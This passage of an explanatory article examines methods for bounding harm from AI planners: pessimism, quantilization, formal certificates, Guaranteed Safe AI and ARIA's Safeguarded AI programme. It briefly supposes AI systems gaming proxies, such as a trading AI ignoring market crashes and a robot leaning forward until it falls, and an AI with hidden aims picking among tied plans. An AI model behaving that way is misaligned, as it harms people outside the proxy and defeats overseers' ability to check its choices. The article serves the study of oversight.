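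Pessimistic planning discourages the search from going where little is known. It subtracts a margin for error from each plan's estimate and picks the plan with the highest remainder. If every estimate is within its margin of the true value, then

true value of chosen plan ≥ its estimate − its margin

≥ estimate of best plan − margin of best plan

≥ true value of best plan − 2 × margin of best plan.

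The middle step holds because the chosen plan has the highest remainder. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the truly best plan, however unreliable the estimates of bad plans are. In Arbital's example, subtracting two standard deviations leaves the top good action at about $8 and the top bad one below −$100. Because the bound depends on the best plan's margin, pessimism needs data about good plans. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that training on an ordinary reward model can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

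Pessimistic planning passes over good plans that nobody has tried. In the earlier choice between a careful estimate of $22 million and a rough one of $26 million, subtracting two standard deviations leaves $16 million and $10 million. The company would choose the first plan and never learn whether the second was worth $26 million. The guarantee also fails if the margins are too narrow. When one model supplies both the estimates and the margins, the margins may be narrowest for the plans with the wrong estimates, and a wide search will find those plans.

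### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed another limit while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The crash is a harm that the proxy leaves out. Taylor's method, quantilization, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those of human traders. It ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each action's chance proportional to how common it was in the original distribution.

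Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. An action in the top fraction has probability D(a)/q under quantilization, and an action below the cutoff has probability zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, a property that Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out with a proof. The expected hidden cost is then

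sum of (new probability × c(a)) ≤ sum of (D(a)/q × c(a)) = (1/q) × ordinary hidden cost.

The overseer needs to know only how much harm ordinary behaviour does on average, not which actions are harmful. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary behaviour are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and its hidden harm averages 1.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed average value |
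|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 2 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 114 | 5 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 118 | 10 | 108 |
| 0.01 | 127 | 100 | 27 |

A smaller q raises the score slowly but the possible harm quickly. Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee in this setting, because if a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, all of the hidden harm might come from that action.

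Picking the best of N ordinary plans has a similar guarantee. A plan can win only if it is among the N sampled, and the chance of that is at most N times its ordinary probability. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most N times the ordinary level. That bound may be acceptable with ten plans, but with 8,192 it is useless unless ordinary plans are almost perfectly safe.

The guarantee weakens if ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits. Ordinary actions may then do little net harm on average only because rare benefits offset frequent harms, and quantilization might drop the actions that bring those benefits. Carey shows that if these benefits have no upper limit, only imitating ordinary behaviour has any guarantee. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become ten billion times as likely as it is under ordinary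 behaviour. Applying quantilization once to a whole course of action avoids this, but requires examples of whole courses of action.

Carey tested the method on three computer games in which the proxy differed from the true aim. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and ordinary optimization produced one that leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the optimizer in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

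The method also needs a trustworthy set of ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a set would come from, and warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Staying close to ordinary behaviour offers little protection if that behaviour includes the proxy's worst error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has five possible outputs and starts with an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrated rare outputs, an unrestricted search raised the true reward to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40, while a restricted search ended at 0.60. When the proxy overrated the most common output, a restricted search lowered the true reward to 0.04.

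Quantilization mainly gives up plans that people would almost never think of. To have a good chance of picking a plan that turns up once in a million ordinary attempts, an overseer would have to set q near one in a million, and the hidden harm could then be a million times the ordinary level. Losing such plans matters little for scheduling deliveries, where many ordinary plans are nearly as good as the best, but it matters a lot for designing a new drug, where the overseer may want an AI system because ordinary attempts have failed.

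## How much assurance does a formal guarantee about an AI's plan give?

Quantilization limits the average harm from the plans an AI system might pick, but gives no assurance about the one it picks. A formal guarantee is a computer-checkable proof that the chosen plan meets stated requirements. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, so the doubt about a proved plan is in its inputs rather than its logic.

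### From a request to a certificate

Suppose the workshop's owner describes the two products to an AI system in a few sentences and asks for the best plan for the week. The system has to turn those sentences into a mathematical problem and pass it to a solver, the program that computes the plan.

| Step | What a computer can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the objective and constraints | The formulas are complete | Whether they match what the owner meant |
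| Filling in the input values | Every number is present | Whether the numbers are true |
| Writing code for the solver | The code runs and matches the formulas | Whether the formulas were right |
| Solving | The plan satisfies the coded constraints | Whether the workshop can carry it out |
| Certifying | No other plan that satisfies them scores higher | Whether the code describes the real workshop |

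*IR2Solve* (2026) separates interpreting a request from implementing it in code. Mistakes in interpretation are harder to catch. *SemOPT* (2026) calls an error syntactic if the code fails to run or the solver finds no feasible plan, and semantic if the code runs but answers the wrong problem. A syntactic error is obvious at once. But if the owner mentions the three-hour machine reset and the AI system leaves it out, the code still runs, the solver reports an optimal plan and the certificate is valid, even though the plan overruns.

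### How often AI systems write the right problem

*Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) tested 11 general-purpose models on 561 written problems with verified answers. Across all models, 69.1 percent of answers were correct. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Correct | No optimal solution | "Optimal" but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 512 | 39 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 447 | 91 | 23 |
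| Claude Opus 4.6 | 442 | 83 | 36 |

The last column matters most to an overseer, who can't tell these cases from correct ones by looking at the solver's output. These cases made up 2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's optimal results and 7.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. All three models have newer successors, which probably make fewer such mistakes.

Tests of this kind usually compare only the final value with the correct one, so a wrong formulation can pass. Suppose the workshop has promised a customer at least 10 units of x, but the AI system leaves this requirement out of its formulation. The plan still contains 20 units and earns 1,800, so the test counts it as correct. If x later earns only 19, the same formulation produces a plan with no x, which breaks the promise to the customer.

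The answer keys are also unreliable. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that 15 to 54 percent of the answers in common benchmarks are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly would score only 46 percent against a key that is 54 percent wrong.

Models do worse on larger problems. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) cites a test of 223 industrial problems with between a thousand and a million variables, on which models specially trained for this work got at most 5.5 percent right. That figure doesn't cover the strongest general-purpose models. *FrontierOR* (2026), which also uses large problems, found that wrongly specified constraints were among the most common failures. Such errors are the most likely to make a plan impossible to carry out.

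### Where the numbers come from

Many tests give the model the input numbers. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026), for example, the model receives the data with the problem and only has to build the formulation. *NLData2Opt* (2026) is closer to practice, because models must derive or predict some of the inputs from data. Some of the programs they wrote ran but gave the wrong value.

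There is less evidence on whether AI systems treat uncertain inputs as uncertain. *DAOpt* (2025) describes the use of AI systems for optimization under uncertainty as largely unexplored, and introduces a test of whether plans stay feasible on new data. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can write robust versions of a problem, but the prompt tells them which inputs are uncertain and what protection to provide. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model would notice the uncertainty without being told.

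Some newer systems track uncertainty in their input numbers. *YUKTI* (2026) treats numbers supplied by a language model as uncertain and samples different values for them. *SAILOR* (2026) records every number the model had to guess and assigns each a range of plausible values. It then asks the user about the guesses that most affect the solution, updates the code and solves the problem again.

*SAILOR* illustrates sensitivity by how far the optimal value moves as an input varies. In the workshop, a 5 percent error either way in the earnings from x moves the optimal value between 1,770 and 1,830. The same error in x's machine hours moves it only between 1,782 and 1,822, because the plan is recomputed for the new hours. A system that used only this measure to choose its questions would ask about earnings first, although only the error in machine hours can make the original plan impossible.

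### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose placing a formal check between an AI system and the world. The design has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the actions against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

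In the workshop, the specification could be that a plan uses at most 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours. The world model would contain the hours each unit takes, and the verifier would multiply these by the planned quantities and add up the totals. It would only have to prove that the plan is acceptable, not that it is the best one.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. At the weak end, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and the verifier runs a few tests. At the strong end, experts have audited the model or derived it from physical laws, and the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. The specification is still a proxy for what people want, so a capable planner may satisfy it while causing harm that the specification doesn't cover.

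Existing world models for robots and self-driving cars are mostly built for prediction. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that these models often leave out the assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safe operating conditions, all of which a verifier needs the model to include. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, but this brings back the risk of semantic errors.

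### Uncertainty without probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues let the world model return a set of probability distributions, so it doesn't need a probability for everything. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds under every distribution in the set, which is the same caution that DRO applies to an ambiguity set.

Suppose the workshop plans 18 units of x and 62 of y. The time for each unit of x varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 hours, but nobody knows its average, only that it lies between 1.95 and 2.05 hours. Each unit of y takes exactly one hour. At the worst average, 2.05, the plan needs 98.9 machine hours on average, with a standard deviation of 0.42, so the probability of exceeding 100 hours is about 0.5 percent. The verifier can certify that figure without assuming anything about which average in the range is most likely.

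The certificate is reliable only if the range is correct. If the range is based on twenty-five timings, there is about a 0.6 percent chance that the true average is above 2.05, which is already more than the certified risk of 0.5 percent. If the world model leaves out the three-hour reset, and x takes 2 hours on average, the plan will overrun about 99 percent of the time, but the certified risk would still be 0.5 percent.

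To allow for a wrong world model, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1 percent, the formula gives a 90 percent chance that the plan stays safe for 100 steps and a 37 percent chance for 1,000. These figures are lower limits, because a plan can stay safe even when the model is wrong. But the proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it. The formula also fits occasional errors better than it fits a missing reset, which makes the model wrong every week.

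Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend guarantees for limited periods, monitoring for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup to take over. They also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems are dangerous, since a system needs one to carry out complicated plans reliably. But an AI system could have an accurate model that no person can read or audit, which weakens their argument.

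### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build tools for such guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

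The plan has changed substantially since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a phase for training specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million from that phase into an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million.

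Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, sets out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), where she also concedes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She expects that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the money therefore goes to helping people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Planning tools with guarantees relative to a formal model remain a possible later application.

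Software is a good place to start, because much of a program's behaviour follows from its code. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to doubts about modelling the physical world. Still, the change means less evidence about guarantees for physical plans. One continuing project is on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and begun working with industrial partners.

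### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that its proofs will apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. He adds that a proof about a physical system needs detailed data on its starting state, which is often unavailable. His example is the Perseverance lander, which put a rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that it would land safely or that its hardware would work.

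Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers him and other critics. She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be inexact and still be right. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct if the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. It doesn't need complete data on the starting state.

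The two also disagree about viruses. Dickson holds that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes to check only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This much narrower test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it would still depend on an accurate model of how the proteins interact.

Suppose an AI system plans the delivery of a vaccine that spoils above 8°C. The vaccine leaves at 4°C in a cool box that warms by at most 0.5°C an hour, provided that the weather stays below 35°C and the lid stays shut. A six-hour trip can then warm it to 7°C at most, so the plan is safe without a forecast of the exact temperature or traffic. Ammann is right that a rough model is enough here, but Dickson is right that the proof can't establish the 0.5°C limit, or that the weather will stay below 35°C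 and the lid will stay shut.

The verifier's caution also rules out some trips that would succeed. For a clinic ten hours away, the worst case is 9°C, so the verifier would reject the trip even if the box usually warms by only 0.3 degrees an hour and the vaccine would arrive at 7°C. Some of these trips can go ahead if the driver monitors the temperature and continues only while the current reading, plus 0.5 degrees for each hour to the nearest refrigerator, stays below 8°C. Ammann describes a similar design, in which a verifier only has to show that a cautious backup could still take over. With monitoring, the trip is safe if the thermometer works, the refrigerators are available and the box never warms faster than assumed.

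Suppose the specification also requires that at least 300 people get vaccinated. The only indisputable attendance range is zero to the whole town, which is too wide to prove that this requirement will be met. A range of 320 to 400 would satisfy the specification, but a proof based on that range is no more reliable than the forecast behind it. Ammann herself considers the approach unsuitable where individual people's choices matter and don't average out. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

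Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, objects that advocates use such closed systems to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to explain why guarantees matter. This objection is fair. He also doubts that useful overapproximations are feasible, and says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The point about monitoring applies only to an unconditional guarantee, because someone still has to check whether the conditions of a conditional one hold.

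### What a more informative certificate would state

A certificate can make its conditions much easier to check. The workshop's proof covers one set of inputs, but a small change makes it cover a whole range. Let c be the earnings from a unit of x. Multiply the machine constraint by c − 20 and the labour constraint by 40 − c, then add them:

cx + 20y ≤ 100(c − 20) + 80(40 − c) = 20c + 1,200.

The right-hand side equals what the plan of 20 units of x and 60 of y earns. The proof works as long as neither multiplier is negative, so the plan stays optimal for any c between 20 and 40. At c = 30, both multipliers are 10, as before. Below 20, making 80 units of y and no x earns more. Above 40, making 50 units of x and no y earns more.

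The same method shows that if x earns 30, the plan stays optimal while y earns between 15 and 30. But each range assumes that the other input stays fixed. If x earns 22 and y earns 23, both are within their ranges, but the plan earns 1,820, while making only y would earn 1,840. A certificate covering both inputs would require x to earn between one and two times as much as y.

When c is exactly 20, every plan with 80 units in total and at most 20 units of x earns 1,600. An AI system with aims of its own could choose among these plans for reasons nobody sees. In her reply, Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI system can only give that answer or decline to answer.

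To check feasibility, the overseer needs the largest value of each input at which the plan still works. Making 18 units of x and 62 of y leaves 38 machine hours for x, so each unit of x can take up to 38/18 = 2.11 hours. The table compares this plan with the nominal one.

| | 20 of x, 60 of y | 18 of x, 62 of y |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings at the estimated inputs | 1,800 | 1,780 |
| Longest machine time per unit of x | 2.00 hours | 2.11 hours |
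| Lowest earnings if x earns 27 to 33 | 1,740 | 1,726 |
| Earnings per unit of x at which another plan is better | below 20 or above 40 | below 20 or above 42 |

For the second plan, the last row compares only plans that would also stay feasible at 2.11 hours. The first plan's predicted value is 20 higher, but the second row shows that it has no margin for slower work. Calculating these limits doesn't require choosing a probability or an uncertainty set. The overseer can ask the people who run the machines whether a unit of x ever takes more than 2.11 hours, a question that is easier to answer than whether the model is accurate.

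A certificate could also list the source of each number, as *SAILOR* does for guesses. It could also state how much of each resource the plan leaves unused, since spare hours can go to a task the model omits. Both plans use all 80 labour hours, so neither could be completed if the model omitted a task that needs labour.
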